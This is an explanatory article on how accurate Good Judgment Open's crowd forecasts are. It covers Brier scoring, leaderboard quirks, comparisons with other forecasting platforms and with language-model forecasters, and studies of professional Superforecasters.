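# How accurate are Good Judgment Open's crowd forecasts?

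## What is a GJ Open crowd forecast, and how is its accuracy scored?

Good Judgment Open (GJ Open) is a free public website where anyone who registers can estimate the probability of future events, such as a candidate winning an election or a prime minister leaving office before a given date. Good Judgment Inc, a private forecasting company, has run it since it opened in 2015. The site and the company both grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Tetlock recounted in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015) that the US intelligence community sponsored a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The Project won, and its most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. Tetlock and Mellers then founded Good Judgment Inc, which hires superforecasters out to corporations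 and governments, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Are You a Super Forecaster*.

Good Judgment also recruits new Superforecasters from the top 2% of GJ Open's forecasters, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021), a critique of how such sites reward their users. The company states in the site's FAQ that GJ Open is not a scientific research project. Users choose which questions to forecast and when, so the site's scores don't come from a controlled experiment.

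### The crowd forecast

For each question, GJ Open displays one crowd probability for every possible answer. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human crowds on questions from five forecasting platforms, including GJ Open. Their paper, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, describes GJ Open's crowd probability as the mean of "the most recent 40% of the forecasts from each forecaster".

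The last three words of that description are ambiguous. Suppose ten people each forecast once on a question, the first six at 30% and the last four at 60%. If the site pools all forecasts and keeps the latest 40%, only the last four count and the crowd forecast is 60%. If it keeps the latest 40% of each person's own forecasts, and a lone forecast always counts, all ten count and the crowd forecast is 42%. The two readings differ most when most people forecast only once, which seems to be common, since one regular user estimated an average of between one and two forecasts per person per question. The pooled reading makes more sense for a rule meant to keep the forecast current. Halawi and colleagues used the crowd forecasts in the platform's own records rather than recomputing them, so their results hold on either reading.

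In their description, the formula for averaging forecasts gives no extra weight to users with good track records.

### The Brier score

GJ Open measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability. For a yes-or-no question, f is the probability given to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Halawi and colleagues use the simplest form, (f − o)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer. GJ Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2. The two errors are always equal, so each GJ Open score is double the score on the 0–1 scale.

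If an event forecast at 70% happens, the error on "yes" is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is the whole score on the 0–1 scale. The 0–2 scale adds the error on "no", (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for a score of 0.18. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.98 on the 0–2 scale, as Honner (2023) calculates in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*.

| Forecast and outcome | 0–2 scale | 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
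| 70%, event happens | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 70%, event does not happen | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 50%, either outcome | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100%, event does not happen | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.25 is no better than coin-flipping on the 0–1 scale, but twice as good as coin-flipping on the 0–2 scale. Academic papers often use the 0–1 scale for the same questions that GJ Open scores on the 0–2 scale, so it is easy to misread a score when the scale isn't given.

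The Brier score is "strictly proper", so a forecaster who believes that an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly 70%.

For questions with more than two possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the answers. In an example from University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a forecaster gives the probability that each of four covid vaccines will prove the most effective in trials, and the score is the sum of four squared errors. This method works less well for prices or dates, which have a natural order, than for vaccines, which don't. When answers are ordered, one can argue that a near miss should be penalized less than a wide one, a point that *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the statistics package scoringrules, makes about the Brier score.

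GJ Open scores questions with ordered answers by splitting the list at each boundary, scoring each split as a yes-or-no question and averaging the results. Suppose a question asks where the oil price will end the year, with bins for under $60, $60 to $80 and over $80, and the price ends above $80. One forecaster gave the bins 10%, 30% and 60%, and another gave them 30%, 10% and 60%. The plain sum of squared errors is 0.26 for both. At the $60 split, the first forecaster had 90% on the correct side and scores 0.02, while the second had 70% and scores 0.18. At the $80 split, both had 60% on the correct side and score 0.32. The first forecaster's average is 0.17, which is better than the second's 0.25 because lower scores are better and the first put more of the remaining probability in the bin next to the correct one.

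The method also changes the score that guessing earns. Someone who spreads probability evenly over three unordered answers always scores 0.67 on the 0–2 scale. Over three ordered bins, each equally likely to be right, an even spread scores 0.44 on average. On a yes-or-no question it always scores 0.50. An average across all of GJ Open's question types therefore can't be compared with any one of these scores.

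### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination. Imagine 200 yes-or-no questions, 60 of which come true. Ana knows the overall rate and says 30% every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't distinguish the questions that come true from those that don't. She scores 0.42 on the 0–2 scale. Ben says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 come true, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 come true. His calibration is also perfect, but he scores 0.18. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does, but her probabilities are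 too close to 50%. She says 60% where he says 90%, and 40% where he says 10%. Her discrimination is as good as Ben's, but poor calibration worsens her score to 0.36.

Ana and Ben would look equal on a calibration chart alone. A Brier score alone can also mislead, because it depends heavily on the questions. If only one event in twenty came true, Ana would score 0.095 by always giving the overall rate, far better than Ben's 0.18, with no insight into individual events. Drawing on experience on GJ Open, Lewis (2023) argues in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, that a score of 0.3 may be good or bad depending on how hard the questions were. A user can get close to 0 by what Lewis calls "forecasting the obvious", for instance by putting 100% on "no" the day before a question closes.

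### Daily scoring and questions that close early

GJ Open scores forecasts every day. If a user forecasts 52% on Monday, that forecast also counts for each later day until the question closes or the user enters a new number. GJ Open does not score the days before a user's first forecast. The score for the question is the average of the daily scores.

Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event happens. A user enters 70% on day three and raises it to 90% on day eight. The user scores 0.18 on each of days three to seven and 0.02 on each of days eight to ten, for an average of 0.12 on the 0–2 scale. Each of these days counts equally, including the last ones, when the answer may be nearly certain. Averaging the crowd forecast's daily scores in the same way combines its accuracy months ahead with its accuracy at the end.

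Averaging over days also undoes the Brier score's properness on some questions, as Sempere and Lawsen prove. Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it does not happen by then it never will, but the question stays open for a full year. An early "yes" closes the question, and the first two weeks become the whole of the score. After a "no", those two weeks are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score, on the 0–1 scale, of

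0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 74%. Reporting the honest 10% gives an expected score of about 0.081; reporting 74% gives about 0.026. The remedy they propose is to weight each score by how much of its scheduled life the question actually ran.

Many GJ Open questions have this form, such as whether a leader will leave office or two parties will sign a deal by some date. The flaw extends from individual users' scores to the crowd's, since averaging the crowd's daily scores over the time each question was actually open would also favour a crowd that starts too high. It is less clear whether the crowd does start too high. Sempere and Lawsen judge the early crowd forecasts excessive on one question, which asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They do not think users inflated their forecasts on purpose, and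 a single question picked by critics cannot show how common the pattern is.

Good Judgment Inc said it already knew of the problem. During the original tournaments, it had raised the matter with IARPA, the intelligence research agency that ran them, but other participants had voted against a correction. It added that its Superforecasters' private platform has a proper scoring rule.

### Relative Brier Scores and leaderboards

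The most visible scores on GJ Open are for individual users. A user's Relative Brier Score is their Brier score minus the crowd's over the same days, so a negative number means the user did better than the crowd. Leaderboards rank users by a version of this score that also accounts for the share of the time each question was open that they had a forecast on it.

The Relative Brier Score doesn't measure the crowd's own accuracy, because it scores each forecaster relative to the crowd. If every other user's forecasts got worse, a forecaster whose accuracy stayed the same would get a better score. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a user who opened a batch of fake accounts and made bad forecasts with them would climb in the rankings while making the site's information worse.

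Sources also differ on which benchmark a user's score is compared with. Sempere and Lawsen define it as the Brier score of the aggregate forecast, whereas Lewis describes it as the median performance of other forecasters on the same questions and dates. These can be far apart. Suppose three users forecast 40%, 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their scores on the 0–2 scale are 0.72, 0.50 and 0.02, with a median of 0.50. The mean of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.32. A newcomer who forecast 55% would score about 0.41, which is better than the median score but worse than the crowd forecast's. Many users may therefore have good relative scores even if very few beat the displayed crowd forecast.

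The leaderboards are noisy even as a ranking of individuals. GJ Open groups questions into "challenges", which are often small, and Lewis argues that small sets reward overconfidence. The top scorer on a single question is typically someone who forecast 0% or 100% on the opening day and got lucky. Lewis's best result, in the top 0.1%, came on a challenge of twelve questions. On many of them Lewis forecast about 20% where the crowd forecast about 40%, and none of those events happened. If all twelve events had been independent and each had a 20% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen was only about 7%. Lewis scored significantly below average on at least one other challenge.

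A former superforecaster from the Good Judgment Project made a similar complaint in an undated discussion on Good Judgment Open, writing that the leaderboards put too much weight on luck. This user and a colleague searched some 18,000 accounts for people with at least 20 scored questions, a Brier score under 0.8 times the median and good results in every challenge, and found 21. These criteria are stricter than a leaderboard's, though 20 questions is still a small sample.

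Users' choice of questions distorts the comparison further. If the crowd stands at 5% and a user knows the event will not happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd's score by only 0.005 on the 0–2 scale. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have average relative scores of −0.05 or better, so answering this question would worsen such a user's average. Lewis adds that GJ Open's political questions tend to attract weaker forecasters than its technical ones, which makes the crowd easier to beat on politics.

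A user who usually beats the crowd can also raise their leaderboard score, without any gain in judgement, by answering every question on the day it opens. In the comments under the essay, one reader argued that the frequency of updates should make little difference if people update at random moments. Another gave a counterexample in which Alice correctly forecasts 20% a year ahead and never returns, while Bob starts too high, at 30%, and steadily lowers his forecast as the year runs out. If the event does not happen, Alice averages 0.08 on the 0–2 scale and Bob averages 0.06.

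The commenters disagreed about whether Bob deserves to win. One said he does, because anyone who checked both forecasts on a random day would do better to trust the more recent one. Another replied that Alice might just lack motivation, which a client could fix by paying her. Outdated forecasts affect the crowd forecast less than they affect individual forecasters. Alice's old 20% keeps counting toward her own score until the question closes, but if the 40% rule pools all users' forecasts, it drops out of the crowd forecast once enough newer ones arrive.

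## How accurate is the crowd, and how does it compare with other platforms?

The broadest published Brier score for the GJ Open crowd is 0.134 on the 0–1 scale, or 0.268 on the scale GJ Open uses. Halawi and colleagues calculated it from 1,168 yes-or-no questions with 342,216 user forecasts. They averaged over every point at which the site had recorded a crowd forecast, both early and late. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said either 16% or 84% on every question would score about the same as the crowd.

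The same dataset covers four other platforms. Metaculus and INFER (formerly CSET Foretell) are forecasting sites much like GJ Open. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the crowd forecast. Polymarket uses real money and Manifold uses play money.

The table also gives each crowd's score on a much smaller test set, which Halawi and colleagues assembled to compare language models with people. They kept only questions that opened after 1 June 2023 and removed those that were badly defined or had little activity.

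| Platform | Full dataset, 0–1 scale | Questions | Test set, 0–1 scale | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFER | 0.079 | 192 | 0.310 | 4 |
| Metaculus | 0.130 | 4,862 | 0.104 | 275 |
| GJ Open | 0.134 | 1,168 | 0.157 | 38 |
| Manifold | 0.155 | 20,319 | 0.200 | 297 |
| Polymarket | 0.158 | 7,123 | 0.127 | 300 |

GJ Open comes third both times, but INFER, which has only four questions in the test set, goes from best to worst, and Polymarket goes from last to second.

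GJ Open's test score is also imprecise. Halawi and colleagues scored each question on up to five dates and calculated a standard error of 0.013 by treating those forecasts as independent. They warn that this probably understates the true error. If the extra dates added no independent information, the standard error would be about 0.029, roughly the size of the gap between GJ Open and Polymarket.

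### Why these scores can't rank the platforms

Even with thousands of questions, a platform's average score depends on its mix of questions. Across the whole test set, the crowds scored 0.063 on healthcare and biology and 0.171 on sports, a far larger gap than the one between Metaculus and Polymarket in the full dataset. The full dataset also includes questions that would not appear on any other site. Halawi and colleagues gave a language model "Will I finish my homework tonight?" as one example of a question to filter out.

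A platform can be more accurate than another on every kind of question and still have a worse average score, if more of its questions are hard. Suppose site A scores 0.04 on easy questions and 0.18 on hard ones, while site B scores 0.05 and 0.20 (lower is better). If 30% of A's questions are easy and 70% of B's are, A averages 0.138 and B averages 0.095.

The timing of forecasts also affects their scores. The five scoring dates in the test set fall mostly near the start of the period a question is open. For a question due to stay open for 70 days, about the average, they are roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. GJ Open's crowd could therefore score worse on the test set than in the full dataset without having become any less accurate.

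The platforms also combine forecasts differently. Metaculus's crowd forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and INFER gives more weight to people with good track records. A difference in scores might come from how the forecasts are combined rather than from the forecasters.

A fair comparison between platforms must score both on the same questions, with the same rules for settling them, on the same days and with the same scoring rule. Comparing individuals within one site is easier. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*) adjusted GJ Open users' Brier scores by subtracting the average score on each question and dividing by the standard deviation. This stops people from gaining an advantage by choosing easy questions. The adjustment doesn't work between platforms with no questions in common, because they have no shared average to subtract.

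### Comparisons on the same questions

Few matched comparisons of forecasting platforms include GJ Open. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared forecasts made over the same period on questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other. *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, on the project-funding site Manifund, described a project that planned to include Good Judgment. A later update listed 43 matched questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but none from GJ Open, and had no results yet.

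Good Judgment Inc has run its own matched tests, but with its professional Superforecasters. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared them with Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings, using 1,756 daily forecasts. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compared them with the GJ Open crowd on 108 questions posted to both groups, but did not include a rival platform.

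*What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, by the pseudonymous blogger firstsigma, compares forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections from the day before the vote. It uses a logarithmic score that gives 10 for a perfect forecast and 0 for saying 50% on everything. GJ Open scored below Metaculus and the polling site FiveThirtyEight, but above the prediction markets. GJ Open lost points to FiveThirtyEight on Nevada's Senate race, and to Metaculus on which party would control the Senate.

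The comparison covers many races, but firstsigma treats the election as roughly one data point because the results were highly correlated. Traders on the markets expected the polls to underestimate Republicans, as in the previous two elections. The polls were fairly accurate, so forecasts close to the polls did better on many races at once. firstsigma very roughly estimates that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to show a statistically significant difference between platforms.

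The midterm results also suggest that weighting users by track record may have helped Metaculus do better than GJ Open. Metaculus had two crowd forecasts at the time, a simple median of recent forecasts and a model that gave more weight to users with good track records. Democrats won the Senate, where the median had given Republicans a 60% chance and the model had given them 46%. GJ Open's overall score was very close to the Metaculus median's, and firstsigma suggests that GJ Open may have missed the benefit of weighting by track record. This is plausible, since GJ Open's formula has no such weighting, but one election is too little evidence to rule out luck.

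Codi and colleagues (2022) combined human forecasts about Covid-19 from GJ Open and Metaculus and compared them with those of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined computer models. According to Collins's *Forecasting Platforms*, the human forecasts were better on three of six predictions of new cases and four of six predictions of new deaths. Twelve predictions are too few to show that either approach is better, and the pooled results don't show how GJ Open's accuracy compares with Metaculus's.

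### How often the crowd is on the right side

A simpler measure of accuracy is how often a crowd leans toward the correct answer. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021) studied this in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, using 441 yes-or-no questions from GJ Open and 96,664 forecasts with written justifications. Half the questions were open for 59 days or less.

For each day that a question was open, a "weighted vote" combined each person's latest forecast from the previous ten days. This is roughly the same as checking whether the average forecast is above 50%. Forecasts of 99%, 45% and 45% average 63%, so they produce a "yes" even though two of the three people lean toward "no".

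Kotamraju and Blanco also trained a neural network to combine the forecasts, using each question's wording and the forecasters' justifications as well as the probabilities. They tested both methods on 88 questions they had kept out of the training data.

| Part of the question's life | Weighted vote correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 72.0% of days | 78.7% of days |
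| Second quarter | 72.2% | 79.8% |
| Third quarter | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| Last quarter | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| All days | 78.0% | 81.3% |

The weighted vote barely improved during the first half of the time a question was open, and most of its gain came near the end. Its errors were concentrated in a minority of questions. It was right on more than 99% of days for the easier half of the questions, but on only 29% of days for the hardest quarter, which is far worse than guessing.

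These percentages measure how often the crowd favored the right answer, not how well calibrated its forecasts were. If an event happens, forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as correct. Suppose two crowds are each on the right side 78% of the time. One always puts 78% on the answer it favors, so it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.17 on the 0–1 scale. The other always puts 99% on its favored answer and scores 0.22. Both would get the same rating on Kotamraju and Blanco's measure. Someone who always said "no" would also rate highly if most of the events didn't happen.

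The weighted vote also differs slightly from the crowd forecast that GJ Open displays. It leaves out forecasts without a justification and selects recent forecasts by a different rule.

The neural network was right on 78.8% of days with the probabilities alone, and adding the written justifications raised that by about 2.5 percentage points. The gain grew from 1.4 points in the first quarter of the time a question was open to 3.6 points in the last. Even so, the network did worse than the simple vote in the last quarter, perhaps because it had no information about how close the question was to closing.

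Kotamraju and Blanco defined the hardest questions as those on which simple voting had failed most often. On the hardest quarter, the network was right on 64% of days, compared with 29% for the vote, but it did worse than the vote on the other three quarters. Almost any method that made different mistakes would look better than voting on questions chosen this way, and nobody can identify these questions before the answers are known.

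Kotamraju and Blanco also read 400 justifications, half for correct forecasts and half for wrong ones, all written on days when their best model was wrong. Of the justifications for wrong forecasts, 62.5% lacked a logical argument, compared with 47.5% of those for correct forecasts. Justifications for wrong forecasts were also about twice as likely to refer to earlier forecasts, including the crowd's (31.5% against 16%). Some users may have been repeating the crowd forecast instead of adding information.

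### Why one study found 92% and another 77%

Two larger datasets give very different figures for how often human crowds favor the correct answer. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from Metaculus, GJ Open and CSET Foretell, and found that the crowd was right on 92.4% of the yes-or-no questions in the test set. Halawi and colleagues quote this as 92.8% and report 77.0% for the crowds in their own test set, which they take as a sign that their questions were harder.

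Much of the gap comes from when the forecasts were made. Zou and colleagues used the last crowd forecast before each question closed, when the answer was often nearly clear, while Halawi and colleagues averaged over dates that were mostly near the start of each question. In Zou and colleagues' data, the crowd becomes steadily more accurate as the answer approaches.

The mix of platforms also differs. Autocast has no questions from prediction markets, whereas Polymarket and Manifold supplied about two-thirds of Halawi and colleagues' test questions. Excluding those two markets and weighting the remaining platforms by their number of questions raises the crowd accuracy in that test set from 77% to about 84.5%, which accounts for about half the gap. Timing alone could explain the other half, about eight percentage points, since Kotamraju and Blanco's weighted vote was ten points more accurate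 in the last quarter of the time a question was open than on an average day.

The GJ Open crowd was right 72.6% of the time in Halawi and colleagues' test set, close to the 72% that Kotamraju and Blanco found for the first half of a question's life. The agreement is reassuring, although one figure comes from 38 questions and the other from 88.

Zou and colleagues describe GJ Open's crowd forecast as the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts, while Halawi and colleagues describe it as a mean. This disagreement doesn't affect either team's results, because both used the platform's own records. Zou and colleagues' wording is more consistent with the site pooling everyone's forecasts before selecting the latest 40%.

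### Is the crowd well calibrated?

Both teams report that human crowds are well calibrated, but neither gives a separate result for GJ Open. Halawi and colleagues' calibration curve combines all five platforms. They also report a calibration error of 0.38 for the crowd and 0.42 for their AI system, which would be very large gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. These numbers probably measure total error instead, because they are close to 0.386 and 0.423, the square roots of the Brier scores.

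Zou and colleagues combined data from three platforms and found a calibration error of 8% for the crowd and 40% for their largest model of one type. Their calibration curve may also fail to show a tendency to give "yes" too much probability. To balance their dataset, they added a reversed copy of each yes-or-no question. For example, they paired a question about whether a leader will resign with one about whether the leader will stay. If the curve includes these copies, the bias would cancel out. Sempere and Lawsen suspected this bias in early forecasts on one GJ Open question.

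Zong and colleagues published calibration curves for GJ Open alone, but these cover individual forecasts by the 500 best and 500 worst users in their sample, not the crowd forecast. Even if individuals are well calibrated, their average may not be. Suppose two forecasters are predicting whether two fair coins will both land heads, and each sees a different coin land. Each says 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, so both are perfectly calibrated. But their average is 50% when both coins land heads, which makes the event certain, and 25% when only one does, which makes it impossible.

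### GJ Open as a yardstick for AI forecasters

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues' AI system, which combined versions of GPT-4 with news searches, scored 0.193 on the 38 GJ Open questions, compared with the crowd's 0.157. Those questions can't fairly test newer models. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) points out that Halawi and colleagues' questions had all resolved by January 2024, before the end of newer models' training data.

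AI forecasters have since nearly caught up with human professionals. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 new questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The best AI systems of late 2026 can therefore probably match an open crowd like GJ Open's, though the tournament didn't test this directly. A large crowd may be harder to beat than ten professionals, since Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the whole crowd beat groups of its 5 to 30 best forecasters.

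## How much more accurate are professional Superforecasters?

On the same questions, the combined forecasts of Good Judgment Inc's professional Superforecasters had about 25% less error than the GJ Open crowd's. This result comes from *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper published by the company and the main direct comparison of the two groups.

The comparison covers 108 questions over six years, on elections, economic policy, Covid-19 and other geopolitical events. The average question stayed open for 214 days. At least one forecast was made by each of 219 Superforecasters and 14,179 GJ Open users. The average Superforecaster answered 25 questions and made almost 11 forecasts on each, while the average GJ Open user answered fewer than three and made 2.8 forecasts on each. Superforecasters also revised their forecasts in smaller steps, of 3.6 percentage points compared with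 5.9 for GJ Open users.

### Matching forecasts by day

Because forecasts usually improve as a question nears resolution, Karvetski compared the groups only on days when at least one person from each had entered a forecast on the same question. These 16,358 question-days averaged about three Superforecaster forecasts and six GJ Open forecasts each. Karvetski averaged each group's scores for each question-day, then averaged the results across all question-days. In a second comparison, Karvetski combined each group's forecasts into one before scoring it.

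| Error, 0–2 scale | GJ Open | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual forecast | 0.259 | 0.166 | 35.9% lower |
| Combined forecast | 0.195 | 0.146 | 25.1% lower |

Combining forecasts reduced GJ Open's error by 25% and the Superforecasters' by 12%. Combining forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, and GJ Open users disagreed with one another more than Superforecasters did. Even so, GJ Open's combined forecast was less accurate than the average individual Superforecaster.

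In probability terms, the gap is smaller than "25%" may suggest. On yes-or-no questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said either 11% or 89% would score about the same as GJ Open's combined forecast, while one who always said 8% or 92% would score about the same as the Superforecasters'.

Karvetski also tracked how individual forecasters' errors changed as questions neared resolution. GJ Open users' average error just before resolution was about the same as the Superforecasters' 30 days earlier. The Superforecasters' lead over the crowd forecast is probably shorter than 30 days, because aggregation roughly halves the gap between the groups. The averages at different times also cover different questions, since a question that was open for only 60 days isn't included in the average at 300 days.

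### Calibration, discrimination and noise

GJ Open users' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for Superforecasters. The GJ Open users were overconfident. Outcomes they gave almost no chance (0.4% on average) happened 6.5% of the time.

Superforecasters were also better at discrimination, which Karvetski measured with AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for an outcome that happened gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast for an outcome that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. GJ Open users scored 0.867 and Superforecasters 0.950. On average, Superforecasters gave a probability of 74% to outcomes that happened and 12% to those that did not, while GJ Open users gave 68% and 16%.

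These calibration and AUC figures use all 167,622 forecasts, without matching them by day. Superforecasters updated much more often, so their forecasts may have come at different times and on a different mix of questions. Some of the gap could reflect those differences instead of better judgement.

Finally, Karvetski measured how much people in the same group disagreed on the same question on the same day. The standard deviation was 10.2 percentage points for GJ Open users and 4.6 for Superforecasters. Karvetski interprets the lower figure as greater reliability. But Superforecasters work in teams, as Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* explains, and people who share their reasoning tend to agree whether or not they are right.

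### How well does the white paper hold up?

Karvetski worked for the company that sells the Superforecasters' predictions, and the company had an interest in finding a large gap. That makes it more important to check the numbers against other data, though it doesn't by itself make them wrong.

Like Zong and colleagues' curves, the calibration results describe individual forecasts, not the crowd forecast. If one overconfident user says 100% and another says 60%, their average is 80%, which is less extreme than the first user's forecast. The open crowd could therefore be well calibrated even though its members are not.

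The combined score of 0.195 isn't the score of the crowd forecast that GJ Open displayed, either. Karvetski used Good Judgment Inc's aggregation methods but didn't give the formula or say whether each day's aggregate included earlier forecasts. If it didn't, GJ Open's daily aggregate typically combined about six forecasts. The site received about 1,000 forecasts per question, so a crowd forecast using the latest 40% could include up to 400. In that case, the displayed forecast might have scored better than 0.195. It might also have scored worse, if the company's formula is better than the site's simple one.

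Comparing forecasts made on the same day gives both groups access to the same news. But because GJ Open is public, Superforecasters could also look up the crowd's forecast on a question before giving their own, while GJ Open users could not see the Superforecasters' private platform. Some of the Superforecasters' accuracy may therefore have come from the open crowd, though this doesn't matter to a client who only wants the most accurate forecast.

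Karvetski also sorted the days by how badly GJ Open users did. On days when the users' average error was 0.50, the Superforecasters' was 0.28. On days when the users' error was 2.00, the worst possible score, the Superforecasters' was 1.22. As with Kotamraju and Blanco's hardest questions, this way of sorting would favour the Superforecasters even if the groups were equally good, so these results don't show that their advantage is largest on hard questions.

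Suppose two equally skilled forecasters each say 60% or 80% at random about events that all happen. Each scores either 0.32 or 0.08, and averages 0.20. If we look only at the days when one of them scored 0.32, the other still averages 0.20 and appears 37.5% more accurate because of regression to the mean. The days with a score of 2.00 are an extreme case. Every GJ Open user who forecast on such a day must have put 100% on a wrong answer, which is likely only when very few people forecast. The overall averages in the table avoid this problem because they include every matched day.

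The white paper gives no confidence intervals. Its 16,358 question-days come from only 108 questions, about 150 days each. A single surprising election result can hurt a group's scores on all 150 days, so the effective sample size is much closer to 108 than to 16,358.

### A check against the original tournament

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in data from the Good Judgment Project. Its co-authors include Mellers and Tetlock, the founders of Good Judgment Inc, so it is not a fully independent check. The paper does describe its aggregation formula and give standard errors.

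The researchers used 136 questions from the tournament's last season, which ended in 2015. The elite forecasters had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. They were chosen on old questions and scored on new ones, so including people who had merely been lucky would have reduced the elite's advantage. Some forecasters worked in teams and gave probabilities, as on GJ Open, while others traded in a play-money prediction market. The ordinary crowds had more than 400 people each, and the elite crowds had 139 in teams and 122 in the market.

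| Method | Ordinary crowd, 0–2 scale | Elite crowd, 0–2 scale | Elite crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 | 27% lower |
| Teams, weighted formula | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% lower |
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% lower |

Across teams and markets together, the elite crowds' scores were better by 0.045 (standard error 0.010). The difference between teams and markets was smaller, at 0.015, and was not statistically significant.

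The market result also helps separate skill from teamwork, because traders in both markets worked independently and the elite advantage was still nearly as large as among the teams. However, assignment was not fully random, because returning elite forecasters chose which system to join.

Atanasov and colleagues tried ten different pairs of elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair. The simple average of each pair's forecasts was more accurate than the ordinary crowd of 430, even when they applied the weighted formula to the ordinary crowd's forecasts.

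The elite and ordinary crowds were about equally well calibrated. Among the teams, the calibration component of the Brier score was 0.009 for the elite crowd and 0.008 for the ordinary one. The elite crowd's advantage came entirely from better discrimination. The large calibration gap that Karvetski found between individuals may therefore mostly disappear when a good formula combines their forecasts.

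Atanasov and colleagues' data can be used to roughly estimate the uncertainty in Karvetski's result. In their analysis, the standard error of the elite advantage within a single system was 0.014. For Karvetski's 108 questions, it would be about 0.016 if the variation between questions were similar. Karvetski's gap of 0.049 between the combined forecasts would then be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 10% to 40% less error, and it would perhaps be wider because Karvetski's method gives long questions extra weight.

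The Superforecasters' advantage is an average over many questions. Scores varied so much between questions that the gap was only about 0.15 standard deviations. A client who buys forecasts on just a few questions could easily find that the ordinary crowd did better.

Superforecasters have also outranked the public on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecast once ranked second, just behind the superforecasters. The public participants were not the GJ Open crowd, so this ranking can't confirm the size of the gap between that crowd and superforecasters.

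### Did Superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives, acknowledged in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that no available data directly compare Superforecasters with US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Karvetski's introduction repeats the popular claim that Superforecasters were 30% more accurate than these analysts, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the same figure for CIA analysts.

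The usual evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and colleagues. They compared the Project's forecasts with those of an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts on 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014. The Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. But as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain, that method combined forecasts from regular participants and Superforecasters. In a comment on a review by the research consultancy Arb, one reader who checked said these were thousands of regular forecasters and several dozen Superforecasters.

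The claim also appeared before the study was complete. In November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed, *Washington Post* editor David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what data he had seen.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an account in which the whole Project beat the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent" and superforecasters beat the Project's own prediction market by about the same margin. The similarity of these two numbers may have added to the confusion.

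Good Judgment Inc has since corrected its website. A copy from March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, credits the 30% advantage to "Good Judgment" rather than to the Superforecasters. The wiki's summary of that page still makes the old claim.

### What could better aggregation do for an open crowd?

The study of intelligence analysts is more encouraging for open crowds than its popular version suggests, because most people in the winning pool were ordinary forecasters. The result depended heavily on how the Project combined their forecasts. Arb's review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), reports that the plain average of the Project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' prediction market. The Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts'.

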